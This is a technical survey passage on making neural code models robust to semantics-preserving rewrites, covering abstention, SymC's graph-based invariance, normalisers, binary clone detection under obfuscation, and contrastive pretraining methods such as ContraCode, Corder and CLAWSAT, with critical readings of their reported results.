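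Without abstention, robustness is 9.1 points higher for GGNN and 12.3 points higher for GNT than after adversarial training alone. On ordinary code, GGNN is 1.0 point more accurate than after normal training, while GNT is 2.7 points less accurate. Even the better network gives a wrong type on at least one variant for a third of all positions. The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from removing edges and how much from training several models.

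The models that can abstain score nearly 100% on this measure of robustness, but so would a model that never answered. GNT gave a correct type for 29.3% of the positions in the original programs. For nine tenths of these, it stayed correct on every variant, and for the rest it abstained on at least one. So GNT was correct on the original and every variant for about 26% of all positions, and GGNN for about 23%. The version without abstention gives two and a half to three times as many robust correct answers, but also many wrong ones.

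In an editor, the abstaining model would fill in about three types out of ten and leave the rest to the programmer. Its answers would almost always be right, which is useful if a wrong type does more harm than a missing one. But many of them may be unnecessary, because the dataset also counts constants such as `16`, which is obviously a number. In the colour example, the model labels `1` and `16` but abstains on the parameters `hex` and `radix`, whose types a programmer would most like to know.

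All the test edits were of kinds used in training, so these figures don't measure how the models handle other kinds. The paper offers only weak evidence about those. The abstaining models made a few mistakes on unedited test programs, and Bielik and Vechev trace these to code structures that appeared in neither the training programs nor the edits.

They also point out that when a prediction depends on only a few nodes of the graph, it is sometimes possible to prove that it stays correct under renaming by checking every valid renaming. They did not run such checks in their experiments. Other researchers have since built networks that are guaranteed to be invariant to a family of rewrites for every program.

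### Invariance built into the network

SymC, the network by Pei and colleagues that gives the same answer when independent statements change places, is an example. It relies on the program dependence graph, which has an arrow from one statement to another if the second must come after the first, for instance because it reads a variable that the first one sets. Consider these three lines:

```python
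a = x + 1
b = x + 2
return a * b
```

Arrows run from each of the first two lines to the third, but not between the first two, so those two can change places. Pei and colleagues formalize such swaps as automorphisms of the graph, which are rearrangements that turn every arrow into an existing arrow. The automorphisms form a mathematical group, so applying one after another gives another automorphism, and each can be undone.

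This definition leaves out some safe swaps. If the last line were `return a`, the first two lines could still change places, but the swap would turn the arrow from `a` into one from `b`, which the graph doesn't have. The network should handle this case anyway, because it builds the graph from the reordered code, where the arrow still connects the line that sets `a` to the return statement.

The guarantee comes from the attention layers, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different places in the input. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted sum over all of them. In SymC, the weight that place i gives to place j is

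a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √m + d_ij)

where q_i and k_j are learned vectors of length m, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The new part is d_ij, a distance in the dependence graph. Half of the layer's attention heads use the longest path to i from the nearest statement that both i and j depend on, and the other half use the longest path to j. SymC counts token positions only within a statement, so the network has no direct information about where a statement stands in the file. The input for each token also includes the number of arrows into and out of its statement, but only d_ij shows how two particular statements are connected.

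When two independent statements swap places, their distances move with them, so each weighted sum has the same terms in a different order and keeps its value. The two statements' vectors also swap places, which does not affect their average or the prediction, even before any training.

### What the guarantee achieved

On method names, SymC scored an F1 of 36.3 before and after reordering, and none of its predictions changed. Nine other models changed 31.4% of their predictions on average, but their scores hardly changed either. WizardCoder, a language model with three billion parameters, went from 33.9 to 34.6 although 14% of its predictions changed, and GPT-4, which changed far more of its predictions, went from 30.3 to 30.7. SymC's guarantee thus made its predictions consistent but didn't protect much accuracy, because reordering did little damage to accuracy even without it. Consistency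 also doesn't imply accuracy, since GGNN changed only 7% of its predictions but was nearly always wrong, with an F1 of 1.6.

Reordering did more harm in compiled code. PalmTree, a language model for machine instructions, was tested on predicting which region of memory an instruction uses. Reordering independent instructions lowered its F1 score from 0.57 to 0.43, while SymC's stayed at 0.86.

Pei and colleagues did not compare SymC with a model trained on reordered copies. In their closest test, they trained SymC and PalmTree on code from some compiler settings and tested both on code from others. SymC scored about a third higher than PalmTree on both seen and unseen settings. The two networks differ in many other ways, so the result is weak evidence about whether guarantees work better than augmentation.

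A cleaner comparison kept the network and its size the same and changed only the distances. SymC, which uses distances in the graph, predicted memory regions with an F1 36.4% higher than a version using ordinary distances in the text, and 14.5% higher than a version in which all distances were the same. Here the restriction improved accuracy. But when Pei and colleagues made the early layers invariant instead of equivariant, accuracy dropped sharply, probably because those layers then discard information that later ones need.

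SymC is not guaranteed to be invariant to transformations other than reordering. Renaming variables lowered its F1 from 38.9 to 37.5, and exchanging for-loops and while-loops lowered it from 37.3 to 35.7. WizardCoder lost 0.1 and 1.3 points on the same two rewrites, so invariance to reordering brought no visible advantage. SymC did better than other models against an attack. Pei and colleagues tested it on variants that the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues had produced to fool a seq2seq model, using edits that included renaming variables and adding dead code. SymC changed its prediction for 26% of the variants, while three other models changed theirs for about half. However, an attack designed to fool SymC would probably succeed more often.

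The guarantee is easier to extend to some rewrites than to others. Renaming fits the theory because it exchanges words in the vocabulary and can be undone. Inserting and deleting code do not form a group, because deleted code can't be recovered from what remains. Pei and colleagues do not know how to write down the group for a compiler's full set of optimisations.

Even for reordering, the guarantee covers only swaps of statements that the dependency analysis finds independent. SymC's analysis conservatively treats any two statements that access memory as dependent. Swapping two such statements is safe if they are actually independent, but it reverses an arrow in SymC's graph, so the prediction may change.

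### Normalising the input

A guarantee doesn't require a special network. A tool can instead rewrite all code into a standard form before the model reads it, both in training and in use. A simple normaliser might number the variables in order of appearance. The function `f` from the beginning and its variant with `uq` in place of `total` then become the same text:

```python
def f(v0):
    v1 = 0
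    for v2 in v0:
        if v2 % 2 == 0:
            v1 += v2
    return v1
```

Normalisation converts each program to a standard form before the model reads it, so any model must give the same answer for two programs that share a standard form. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, study attackers who may apply any chain of permitted rewrites. Normalisation defeats such an attacker completely if every program in the chain has the same standard form. This is easy to achieve when the rewrites only change names, but impossible in general when they involve dead code, because no procedure can always decide whether a piece of code will ever run. For example, a normaliser can delete the code under `if False:` and still miss a condition that is false for a more complicated reason.

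*CoDefense* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) normalises code at several levels of detail. Its evaluation covers three attacks, three pretrained models and three tasks, 27 combinations in all. The normaliser stopped 95.33% of attacks on average, and the defence took 85.86% less time than adversarial training. But two of the three attacks only rename variables, the case in which normalisation can be exact. The third inserts dead code and changes the program's structure. The average may therefore overstate the protection against attackers who avoid renaming, or who know the normaliser and look for rewrites it misses.

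Normalisation also removes information. Numbering the variables removes less than hiding every name, which Yefet and colleagues did with code2vec, because it preserves which uses refer to the same variable. But it still hides the meaning of a name such as `total`. This would be a serious loss for type inference, where a name like `radix` is often the best clue to a type.

### Compiled code and the limits of each design

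In *Fool Me If You Can*, Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how much a model's robustness depends on its input. They tested six models that predict whether two compiled functions do the same thing. This kind of clone detection helps security analysts find known flaws in software when they don't have the source code. The researchers applied eight transformations to 620 programs to make 9,565 variants.

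One transformation moves a function's basic blocks, which are runs of instructions without a jump, to different places in memory but keeps their execution order. BinShot reads the instructions as a sequence, and its recall, the share of matching functions it finds, fell from 0.972 to 0.036. Genius and Gemini read the control flow graph, which records the jumps between blocks and stays the same when the blocks move. Their recall fell much less, from 0.952 to 0.907 for Genius and from 0.905 to 0.857 for Gemini.

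Control flow flattening, which changes the graph by replacing a function's branches and loops with one large switch statement, had the opposite effect. Genius's recall dropped by 0.673 and Gemini's by 0.611, while BinShot held up fairly well. Uhm and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the whole pipeline, from preprocessing to the choice of features. The six models differ in many respects, so the cause of any one gap is uncertain. The best evidence comes from testing the same models on two other code edits. Genius and Gemini withstood the addition of mutually canceling instructions inside the first block, but did worse with junk code behind a jump, which adds a block to the graph.

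Preprocessing has similar weaknesses. BinShot replaces specific registers and addresses with general labels, and this normalisation should undo a simple exchange of registers. But when Uhm and colleagues combined register exchanges with reordered and substituted instructions, BinShot's recall fell from 0.953 to 0.271. An attacker could also make BinShot mistake a function for an unrelated one by adding up to 40 instructions that never run, which worked in at least 94.7% of cases for each of ten target functions. Uhm and colleagues suggest data augmentation as a remedy, but they did not retrain any of the models and leave adversarial training to future work.

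### Narrow guarantees and broad training

The main advantage of a guarantee is that it covers combinations that training can't. Augmentation shows the model only a few of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten independent statements, while SymC gives the same answer for all of them. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, also criticise augmentation for the resources it requires and its lack of guarantees, and propose a defence that needs no training.

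An attacker can get around a normaliser that numbers variables by choosing another transformation, such as inserting dead code or replacing a loop with an equivalent one. Training can include these rewrites, but it gives only partial protection, even against transformations used in training. Springer and colleagues used repeated frequent words as variable names to break a model that had been trained against renaming. The normaliser would have removed those words before they reached the model.

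For a security tool that faces deliberate attacks, it therefore makes sense to use exact methods wherever they exist and adversarial training for the edits they don't cover. SymC, for example, gives the same answer for a program with renamed variables whether or not its statements are also reordered. An attacker gains nothing by reordering, so adversarial training can search only over other edits. Bielik and Vechev removed edges partly to reduce the search in this way, since an adversary can skip every edit at a place that no longer has a path to the prediction.

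## ContraCode: contrastive pretraining on compiler-generated variants

Data augmentation and adversarial training both need a correct answer for every training program, and most code has none. The public CodeSearchNet collection, for example, contains 1,843,099 JavaScript functions, but only 81,487 of them have both a name and a written description. ContraCode, the method Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, can train on the whole collection. It shows an encoder one variant of a function and trains it to pick out another variant of the same function from a large set of unrelated code.

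### Compilers as a source of variants

Web developers often run JavaScript through tools that shorten it or translate it for older browsers. Such tools have to preserve a program's behaviour anyway, so Jain and colleagues built most of their transformations from two of them, Babel and Terser. They used eleven passes, each of which makes one kind of change:

| Group | Passes |
|---|---|
| Code compression | Reformatting, beautification, compression, removing dead code, converting types (`true` becomes `1`), computing constants in advance (`(2 + 3) * 4` becomes `20`) |
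| Identifier modification | Renaming variables with random words, shortening identifiers |
| Regularisation | Inserting dead code, splitting words into tokens in different ways, deleting random lines |

ContraCode's line-deletion pass does not preserve behaviour. It keeps each line with a probability of 90%, so a ten-line function has a 65% chance of losing at least one line. Jain and colleagues included the pass anyway to make the two variants of a function less alike.

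The ContraCode paper describes the other ten passes as correct by construction, but at least two can change a program's behavior. The type conversion can break code that makes strict comparisons, because `true === 1` is false in JavaScript. The dead code includes log messages, which change what a program prints. These errors probably affect few functions.

Most passes give the same result every time, so the variety has to come from how they are combined. For each variant, the tool goes through the passes in a fixed order and applies each one with a set probability. Twenty rounds of this gave 89% of the functions more than one distinct version. Here is `f` in JavaScript, with a variant that combines compression and shorter names:

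```javascript
// original
function f(nums) {
  let total = 0;
  for (const n of nums) {
    if (n % 2 === 0) {
      total += n;
    }
  }
  return total;
}

// variant
function f(e){let t=0;for(const o of e)o%2===0&&(t+=o);return t}
```

Jain and colleagues measured how different such pairs look by counting the token edits needed to turn one program into the other, as a share of the longer program's length. The average was 65% for two variants of the same function and 86% for variants of different functions. The two groups overlap little, since three quarters of the matching pairs scored 73% or less and three quarters of the others scored 82% or more. An encoder could therefore tell most matching pairs from the others just by comparing tokens. The task becomes hard only when there are so many unrelated functions that some look more like the first variant than its true partner does.

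### The InfoNCE loss

ContraCode uses a loss called InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), a paper on predicting the next part of a sequence:

L = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / ( exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ) ) ]

The vector q represents one variant of a function (the query), k⁺ represents another variant of the same function (the positive key), and the sum runs over the vectors k⁻ of unrelated functions (the negative keys). The product q·k measures how similar two vectors are, and lies between −1 and 1 if all vectors have length 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that a classifier choosing among all the keys by their similarity to q picks the positive key, so the loss is the usual classification loss.

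Suppose τ is 0.1 and there are two negatives, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 to the query. If the positive has a similarity of 0.8, the three exponentials are e⁸ ≈ 2,981, e⁵ ≈ 148 and e¹ ≈ 2.7. The positive gets 95% of the total, and the loss is about 0.05. If the positive has a similarity of only 0.4, its exponential is e⁴ ≈ 55. Its share drops to 27%, and the loss rises to about 1.33.

In the bad case, the negative at 0.5 accounts for 72% of the total and the one at 0.1 for only 1%. The gradient pushes each negative away in proportion to its share, so nearly all of the push goes to the unrelated function that the encoder confuses with the query. Raising the temperature τ, which ContraCode sets to 0.07, weakens this effect. With τ at 1, the losses in the two cases would be 0.80 and 1.05, so telling the programs apart would reduce the loss much less.

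Without negatives, the encoder could minimize the loss by giving every program the same vector. With 100,000 negatives, that solution has a loss of 11.5, the same as guessing. More negatives also make the task harder. If all 100,000 had a similarity of 0.1, the positive from the example, at 0.8, would have a loss of 4.5, so the encoder would have to push them all further away.

The 2018 paper also showed that lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between query and key, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. But contrastive learning seems to work because of the score that the loss teaches the network to give each pair, not because it estimates mutual information well. The score reflects how much more often two items occur together than they would by chance. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual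 Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid way to estimate mutual information. When they corrected the loss to give accurate estimates, the resulting representations were no better on later tasks.

### Keeping 100,000 negatives

Re-encoding 100,000 functions at every training step would take far too much computation. The simplest alternative is to use the other programs in the current batch as negatives, but memory limits their number. *CoCoSoDa* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a later method for code search, reports a limit of 199 negatives on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

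ContraCode instead stores the vectors of earlier programs and uses them again. It takes this technique from *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), a paper on images. Each training step goes as follows:

1. A query encoder turns one variant of each function in the batch into a vector.
2. A key encoder, which has the same design but its own weights, does the same with the other variant.
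3. The loss compares each query with its positive key and with more than 100,000 stored keys from earlier batches.
4. Gradient descent updates the query encoder. The key encoder moves a thousandth of the way towards it: θ_k ← 0.999 θ_k + 0.001 θ_q, where θ_k and θ_q are the weights of the two encoders.
5. The new keys join the queue, and the oldest ones leave it.

The key encoder has to change slowly because the stored keys come from earlier versions of it. If it changed quickly, old and new keys would no longer be comparable, and the query encoder could learn to pick out the positive key by how recently it was encoded. In the image experiments, a momentum factor of 0.999 worked much better than 0.9.

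Keys can still grow too old. Jain and colleagues first added 8 keys per step to a queue of about 65,000, so each key stayed for some 8,000 steps. By then, updates had replaced practically all of the key encoder's original weights, and pretraining converged slowly. They then added 96 keys per step to a queue of 125,000, which renewed the queue every 1,300 steps, and pretraining converged much faster. They also enlarged the batch, so the fresher keys may not explain all of the improvement.

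The loss treats every stored key as a different program, even if its function does the same thing as the query. Public code contains many copies of small helper functions, so some negatives are equivalent to the query. He and colleagues point out that InfoNCE also pushes apart two variants of one function if they land in the same batch as separate examples. Their own loss avoids this by allowing several positives. Such pairs should be rare in ContraCode, which normally draws each function once per pass through the data. ContraCode picks both variants at random, whereas a later method, CLAWSAT, has an adversary choose one.

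### Clone detection under attack

To test the encoder, Jain and colleagues collected 274 JavaScript programs that people had written to solve 33 programming problems. The task was to tell pairs of programs that solve the same problem from pairs that solve different ones. They compared the two programs' vectors without any further training. Their metric, AUROC, is the probability that a random matching pair gets a higher similarity than a random non-matching pair, so random guessing scores 50%.

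In the attacked versions of the test, an adversary draws 4 or 16 random variants of one program in each pair and keeps the most harmful one. This is the variant that looks least like the other program if the pair matches, and most like it if the pair doesn't. A successful adversary can therefore push the score far below 50.

| Method | Ordinary code | Worst of 4 variants | Worst of 16 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
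| Comparing the text | 69.6 | 31.6 | 12.1 |
| Untrained Transformer | 72.3 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| MLM | 74.0 | 25.8 | 4.5 |
| ContraCode | 75.7 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
| ContraCode and MLM together | 79.4 | 37.8 | 10.1 |

The last four rows use the same Transformer with 23 million parameters. The MLM model was also pretrained on the transformed code, but this gave it almost no protection. Unlike MLM, ContraCode trains the model to recognize whether two pieces of code are equivalent, and under attack it leads the MLM model by 39 points with 4 variants and 54 with 16.

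ContraCode is only relatively robust, though. It scores 26 points better than guessing on ordinary code but only 8 points better under the stronger attack, losing about two thirds of its advantage. A clone detector with that score, 58, would have little practical use.

The attack also uses the same passes as the pretraining, specifically the compression and identifier groups, and applies them to new programs. The test includes no held-out transformations, such as reordering statements or replacing one kind of loop with another, so it cannot show whether the encoder learned what code does or only learned to ignore the changes that Babel and Terser make.

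On ordinary code, ContraCode beats MLM by 1.7 points, which is not clearly more than the sampling error, and the untrained network by 3.4. Two people who solve the same problem may use different algorithms and data structures, and no pass in the list would produce such differences. If pretraining had taught the encoder to recognise equivalent programs in general, we would expect a larger gain. So most of what it learned probably concerns the passes themselves.

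### What the combined model shows

The model trained on both objectives scores highest on ordinary code by a clear margin, but on the worst of 16 variants it does almost as badly as the MLM model. Choosing among these encoders by standard accuracy would therefore mean picking one that can fail when three or four well-chosen passes are applied to the code.

Jain and colleagues suggest that MLM may teach features that are useful but not robust. Variable names are one example. MLM trains a model to track names, which also help it match ordinary programs that do the same thing, because two people who write code to add up numbers are both likely to name a variable `sum` or `total`. An attacker can mislead a model that relies on these names by changing them.

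The design allows names to remain in the encoder's vectors despite the contrastive objective. During pretraining, the encoder's output passes through two extra layers before reaching the contrastive loss, but clone detection uses the output from before those layers. The encoder can therefore keep the names for MLM while the extra layers filter them out for the contrastive loss. Testing clone detection on the output of the extra layers would show whether this happened.

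Some of the drop could also come from how the test reduces a program's token vectors to one. Jain and colleagues used the best-scoring method for each model, which was averaging for the combined model and taking the largest value in each dimension for the others. They did not report how the combined model performs under attack when it takes the largest values instead.

In later work, He and colleagues showed that the two objectives can be combined. Training on both made every encoder they tried more robust. However, they never trained on the contrastive loss alone, so the encoders might have been more robust without MLM. They also tested with a fixed set of rewrites, which is easier to withstand than an adversary who picks the worst of 16. ContraCode alone therefore seems the better choice for a malware detector, whose opponents choose their edits, while the combined model seems better for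 finding duplicates in an ordinary code base.

### Type inference and method names

Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained encoders on two labeled tasks, and measured only standard accuracy. One task was type inference for TypeScript, with 15,570 training files. They used the Transformer and an LSTM network based on DeepTyper, the model that Bielik and Vechev had trained adversarially. The table gives the percentage of types that each model predicted correctly on its first guess.

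| Network | No pretraining | MLM | ContraCode | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 45.66 | 40.85 | 46.86 | 47.16 |
| LSTM | 51.73 | 50.24 | 54.01 | – |

ContraCode improved the Transformer by 1.2 points and the LSTM by 2.3, while MLM pretraining made both networks worse than no pretraining. This may be because MLM ties the network too closely to the local wording. The labelled data may also have been sufficient already, in which case pretraining can leave the weights in a state that is hard to change.

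Training a model to ignore names helps it predict types, even though names are often the best clue. Fine-tuning can teach the model to use names again, since they help it predict the labels, but this may also make it less robust. None of the fine-tuned models were tested against attacks, so it is unknown how much of the invariance survived.

The second task was to predict method names using the 81,487 labelled examples. ContraCode reached an F1 of 17.24, compared with 12.45 for MLM and 9.39 for code2seq. The abstract claims gains of 2 to 13 points "over competitive baselines" based on comparisons like these. But the same Transformer without pretraining scored 16.86, so ContraCode's pretraining added only 0.4 points, raising precision from 18.1 to 20.3 but lowering recall from 15.8 to 15.0.

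### Which variants helped, and where

To find out which passes mattered, Jain and colleagues pretrained the LSTM without one group at a time and fine-tuned it on type inference again:

| Passes used in pretraining | Types right at first guess |
|---|---|
| All | 52.65 |
| Without renaming and shortening identifiers | 51.94 |
| Without deleting lines | 51.05 |
| Without compression, type conversion, dead-code removal and constants | 50.69 |

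The passes that restructure code were the most useful, and renaming the least. Deleting lines, the only pass not designed to preserve behaviour, contributed 1.6 points, more than twice as much as renaming. Variety thus seems more important for accuracy than strict equivalence. This experiment does not test whether the same is true of robustness.

The differences are small, however. The LSTM scored 51.73 without pretraining, and pretraining with either of the last two groups left out gave a lower score. Pretraining with the full set of passes scored 52.65 here but 54.01 in the main results, an unexplained gap about as large as most of the effects in the table. Establishing the order would take several runs of each version.

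The same kinds of changes hurt performance when Jain and colleagues used them as plain data augmentation while training from scratch on labelled programs. Type inference accuracy fell from 45.66 to 44.14 for the Transformer and from 51.73 to 50.33 for the LSTM, and F1 for method names fell from 16.86 to 15.65. The researchers conclude that the variants are better used in pretraining, and suggest that transformed programs may differ too much from the test programs to be good training examples.

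This is weaker evidence against augmentation than it appears. A type label belongs to a particular token, and most passes move or remove tokens, so for type inference they used only two passes that let them keep track of the labels. One deletes lines, and the other splits words differently. The experiment therefore shows that training on damaged programs can hurt, but provides little evidence about semantics-preserving transformations. The method-name experiment did include renaming and inserted dead code, but it also deleted lines. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who did not delete lines, found that augmentation slightly raised seq2seq's standard F1.

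### Corder: edits to the syntax tree

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Code Retrieval and Summarization via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Bui, Yu and Jiang, 2021) introduced Corder, which was developed at about the same time as ContraCode and also uses a contrastive loss, but with different variants. Corder works on Java and edits the syntax tree in five ways: renaming variables, inserting unused statements, swapping independent statements, exchanging for-loops and while-loops, and turning switch statements into if statements. It takes its negatives from the current batch instead of a queue. Its published loss has no temperature, which is equivalent to setting τ to 1.

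Despite this simpler design, Corder did well at search. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right program comes first in the results, 1/2 if second, and so on. When the query was a piece of code, a Transformer pretrained with MLM scored 0.719 and one pretrained with Corder scored 0.825.

Bui and colleagues also pretrained with one transformation at a time, then fine-tuned the Transformer to find code from an English description. Swapping statements scored 0.639, inserting unused statements 0.581, exchanging loops 0.551, renaming 0.411 and rewriting switch statements 0.403. Using all five together scored 0.728. Renaming scored second lowest even though it applied to 919,823 functions, compared with 64,953 for swapping statements. When every transformation was limited to the same 3,213 functions, renaming scored 0.286 and the other four about 0.4.

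The Corder paper concludes that changing the structure of code is crucial for learning. However, its ranking of transformations may instead reflect what search needs, which would make it a poor guide to robustness. A search for "sum of even numbers" depends heavily on names, and training on renamed pairs teaches the encoder to disregard them. Swapping statements leaves every word in the program, so an encoder can match the two variants by vocabulary alone and remain good at search. Corder's evaluation included no transformed test programs that could decide between these explanations. The Transformer also scored 0.651 without pretraining, higher than when pretrained with any single transformation, so here too the benefit came from variety.

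### TransformCode: normalising names first

*TransformCode* (Xian, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combines contrastive learning with a normaliser that numbers the variables, like the one in the last section. Momentum contrast is then needed only for other rewrites, such as turning `a > b` into `b < a`, adding try-catch blocks or replacing while-loops with for-loops. Xian and colleagues did not test the method on transformed programs. One of their transformations swaps randomly selected statements, apparently without checking whether they depend on each other, so some of the positive pairs are probably not equivalent.

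Unlike ContraCode, they found that using variants in supervised training helped slightly on ordinary code. Accuracy rose from 91.1% to 92.1% in sorting C programs by the problem they solve, and F1 rose from 32.1 to 34.8 in naming Java methods. For the sorting task they also added a contrastive loss, so that gain cannot be credited to augmentation alone.

In clone detection without labels, TransformCode's F1 of 82.4 on a Java benchmark is higher than the 75.0 of an earlier method, InferCode, but the two scores may not be comparable. TransformCode's recall equals its accuracy in every configuration the paper lists. That happens when recall is a weighted average over clones and non-clones, and InferCode's figures may not be averaged this way.

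### CoCoSoDa: giving up equivalence

CoCoSoDa doesn't require a variant to behave like the original. It hides about 15% of the tokens, or replaces them with their type, such as "identifier" or "operator". The result usually isn't a working program, but the method needs no compiler and works for any language. Shi and colleagues start from UniXcoder, an existing pretrained encoder, and continue training with momentum contrast and a queue of 4,096 examples. The training pulls together the representations of a program and its masked copy, and those of a program and its English description.

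Averaged over six languages, CoCoSoDa's mean reciprocal rank for code search was 0.788, compared with 0.744 for UniXcoder. Without masking or replacement it was 0.758, so those changes account for about two thirds of the gain. On JavaScript, CoCoSoDa scored 0.764 and ContraCode 0.688, but ContraCode started from a much smaller network. The comparison with Corder is fairer because Shi and colleagues rebuilt Corder on UniXcoder. On Java, Corder scored 0.727, UniXcoder 0.726 and CoCoSoDa 0.763. Training on equivalent programs thus added almost nothing to an encoder that was already good at search. CoCoSoDa's additional training on descriptions may explain part of its lead, since it scored 0.738 on Java even without masking.

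A rough idea of what a program is about is often enough for search, and masking encourages this by training the encoder to tolerate missing details. But if the mask covers the comparison in `n % 2 == 0` in the function `f`, the copy is identical to a masked copy of a function that adds up the odd numbers with `n % 2 != 0`. Training pulls this copy towards both functions, and so pulls them towards each other. This is acceptable for search but not for bug detection, which depends on such details. Masking also doesn't teach the encoder that a for-loop and a while-loop can do the same thing. Shi and colleagues did not test CoCoSoDa on transformed code, so its better search results are not evidence that it is more robust than ContraCode.

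## CLAWSAT: keeping robustness through fine-tuning

An encoder that is robust to program rewrites after pretraining may lose that robustness during fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to a labelled task with a loss that does not reward invariance. Nobody had attacked ContraCode's fine-tuned models, so its results did not show whether they stayed robust. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that in image recognition, robustness from contrastive pretraining is "easily forgotten" because the two stages train the network for different tasks.

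Adversarial training during fine-tuning is an obvious remedy, but adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust image classifiers, nearly all those on a public leaderboard, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate, depending on the benchmark, and only two beat their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points each.

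Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022) tried to solve both problems for code with *CLAWSAT*, which combines a new form of contrastive pretraining, CLAW, with a new schedule for adversarial fine-tuning, SAT.

### Pretraining on the variant furthest away

Instead of ContraCode's two random variants, CLAW uses three versions of each program: the original P, a random variant t_rand(P), and an adversarial variant t_adv(P), which the current encoder places as far as possible from the original. It trains the encoder weights θ to solve

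min_θ E[ ℓ(P, t_rand(P)) + ℓ(t_rand(P), t_adv(P)) ]

where t_adv(P) = argmax_{P'} ℓ(P, P')

Here ℓ is a contrastive loss like InfoNCE, with the other programs in the batch as negatives. This is a two-level optimisation problem. The best encoder depends on the adversarial variants, and the worst variants depend on the encoder, so the training alternates between the two for every batch:

1. With the encoder fixed, the adversary picks a random place in each program and uses gradients to choose the word there that increases the loss most.
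2. With the variants fixed, a gradient step on θ pulls the three versions of each program together.

For the function `f` that adds up even numbers, the adversary might rename `nums` to `path` if that makes the encoder place the function among file-handling code. This adversary can work on unlabelled code because it measures the effect of a change using only the original program, whereas the adversaries in earlier sections needed the correct answer.

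CLAWSAT uses six of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' eight transformations, omitting try-catch blocks and loop unrolling. Four replace a word, and two insert a statement.

To check the result, Jia and colleagues took 100 test programs and found the training program closest to each one. After an attack on the test program, the closest training program stayed the same for 68% of them with CLAW and 57% with ContraCode.

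### What survives fine-tuning

They then isolated the effect of pretraining by freezing the encoder and training only the part of the network that produces the answer. The task was to summarise Python methods in a few words. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole network, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training. Each cell gives F1 on ordinary code, followed by F1 under attack.

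| Fine-tuning | ContraCode | CLAW |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen | 25.46 / 15.47 | 25.45 / 19.05 |
| Whole network, ordinary training | 36.28 / 28.97 | 36.57 / 29.97 |
| Whole network, adversarial training | 32.80 / 32.39 | 32.97 / 32.65 |

With the encoder frozen, CLAW is 3.6 points more robust on Python without losing accuracy. (The paper's text gives the gain as 4.38 points, which does not match its table.) On Java the gain in robustness is only 0.5 points. When the whole network is fine-tuned, the gain on Python shrinks to 1.0 point with ordinary training and 0.3 points with adversarial training.

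Jia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overrides what pretraining achieved. That is true of CLAW's lead over ContraCode, but scores under attack rose with fine-tuning, because an encoder that can adapt to the task does better on both ordinary and attacked code. In the same experiments, ContraCode's pretraining made the fine-tuned model more accurate but no less sensitive to these edits. ContraCode lost 7.3 points under attack, while a network without pretraining scored 33.33 on ordinary code and lost 7.2 points under attack.

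Adversarial fine-tuning makes the two scores nearly equal, but it lowers the score on ordinary code by about 3.5 points. The size of this drop is uncertain, since another table in the paper lists scores of 35.88 and 31.29 for ContraCode after adversarial fine-tuning on the same task.

### The staggered schedule

Ordinary adversarial training attacks each batch as it comes up. Staggered adversarial training (SAT) separates the two kinds of training:

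1. In each pass through the data, the model first trains on all the ordinary programs.
2. After every τ-th pass, it goes through the batches again. The adversary attacks each batch using the current model, and the model trains on the attacked programs.

Jia and colleagues tried values of τ up to 10 and got the best results with τ = 1. They argue that less frequent attacks let the model learn the task without losing what it gained in pretraining. The weights did stay closer to their pretrained values after SAT (a distance of 233) than after ordinary adversarial training (323), though training without attacks moved them least (208).

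However, with τ = 1 the published algorithm still attacks every batch once per pass, so the attacks are not rarer. The main change is that a full pass over ordinary code comes before the attacks, which doubles the number of weight updates. Standard training with twice as many updates would have been a useful comparison, although the models had roughly converged after the ten passes used.

More recent work on images supports the idea that the order matters. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that using full-strength attacks from the start delays learning of the task, on one dataset by more than 30 passes. They instead increased the strength gradually from zero, which raised one model's accuracy at recognising types of aircraft from 7.7% to 73.8% on ordinary images and from 4.8% to 32.0% on attacked ones. SAT changes when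 the attacks happen, not how strong they are, but it also gives the model a chance to learn the task first.

### Results against ContraCode

The main experiments used encoders pretrained on about 500,000 Python or 600,000 Java methods. The tasks were summarisation, predicting the next six tokens of a program, and deciding whether two programs are clones. The network was a two-layer LSTM, and the scores are averages over five runs. Each cell again gives the F1 on ordinary code, then the F1 under attack.

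| Task | ContraCode | ContraCode with SAT | CLAWSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Python | 36.28 / 28.97 | 41.01 / 39.80 | 42.12 / 40.70 |
| Summarisation, Java | 41.37 / 33.01 | 41.27 / 38.14 | 41.77 / 38.80 |
| Completion, Python | 57.70 / 54.83 | 58.04 / 57.01 | 58.80 / 57.21 |
| Clone detection, Java | 69.25 / 68.86 | 69.47 / 69.08 | 69.73 / 69.25 |

CLAWSAT scores highest in every comparison, but Python summarisation is the only task where accuracy on ordinary code rises by much more than a point. The gains there depend on the network. With the LSTM, CLAWSAT beat ContraCode by 5.8 points on ordinary code and 11.7 under attack, but with a six-layer Transformer the margins were 1.5 and 2.7.

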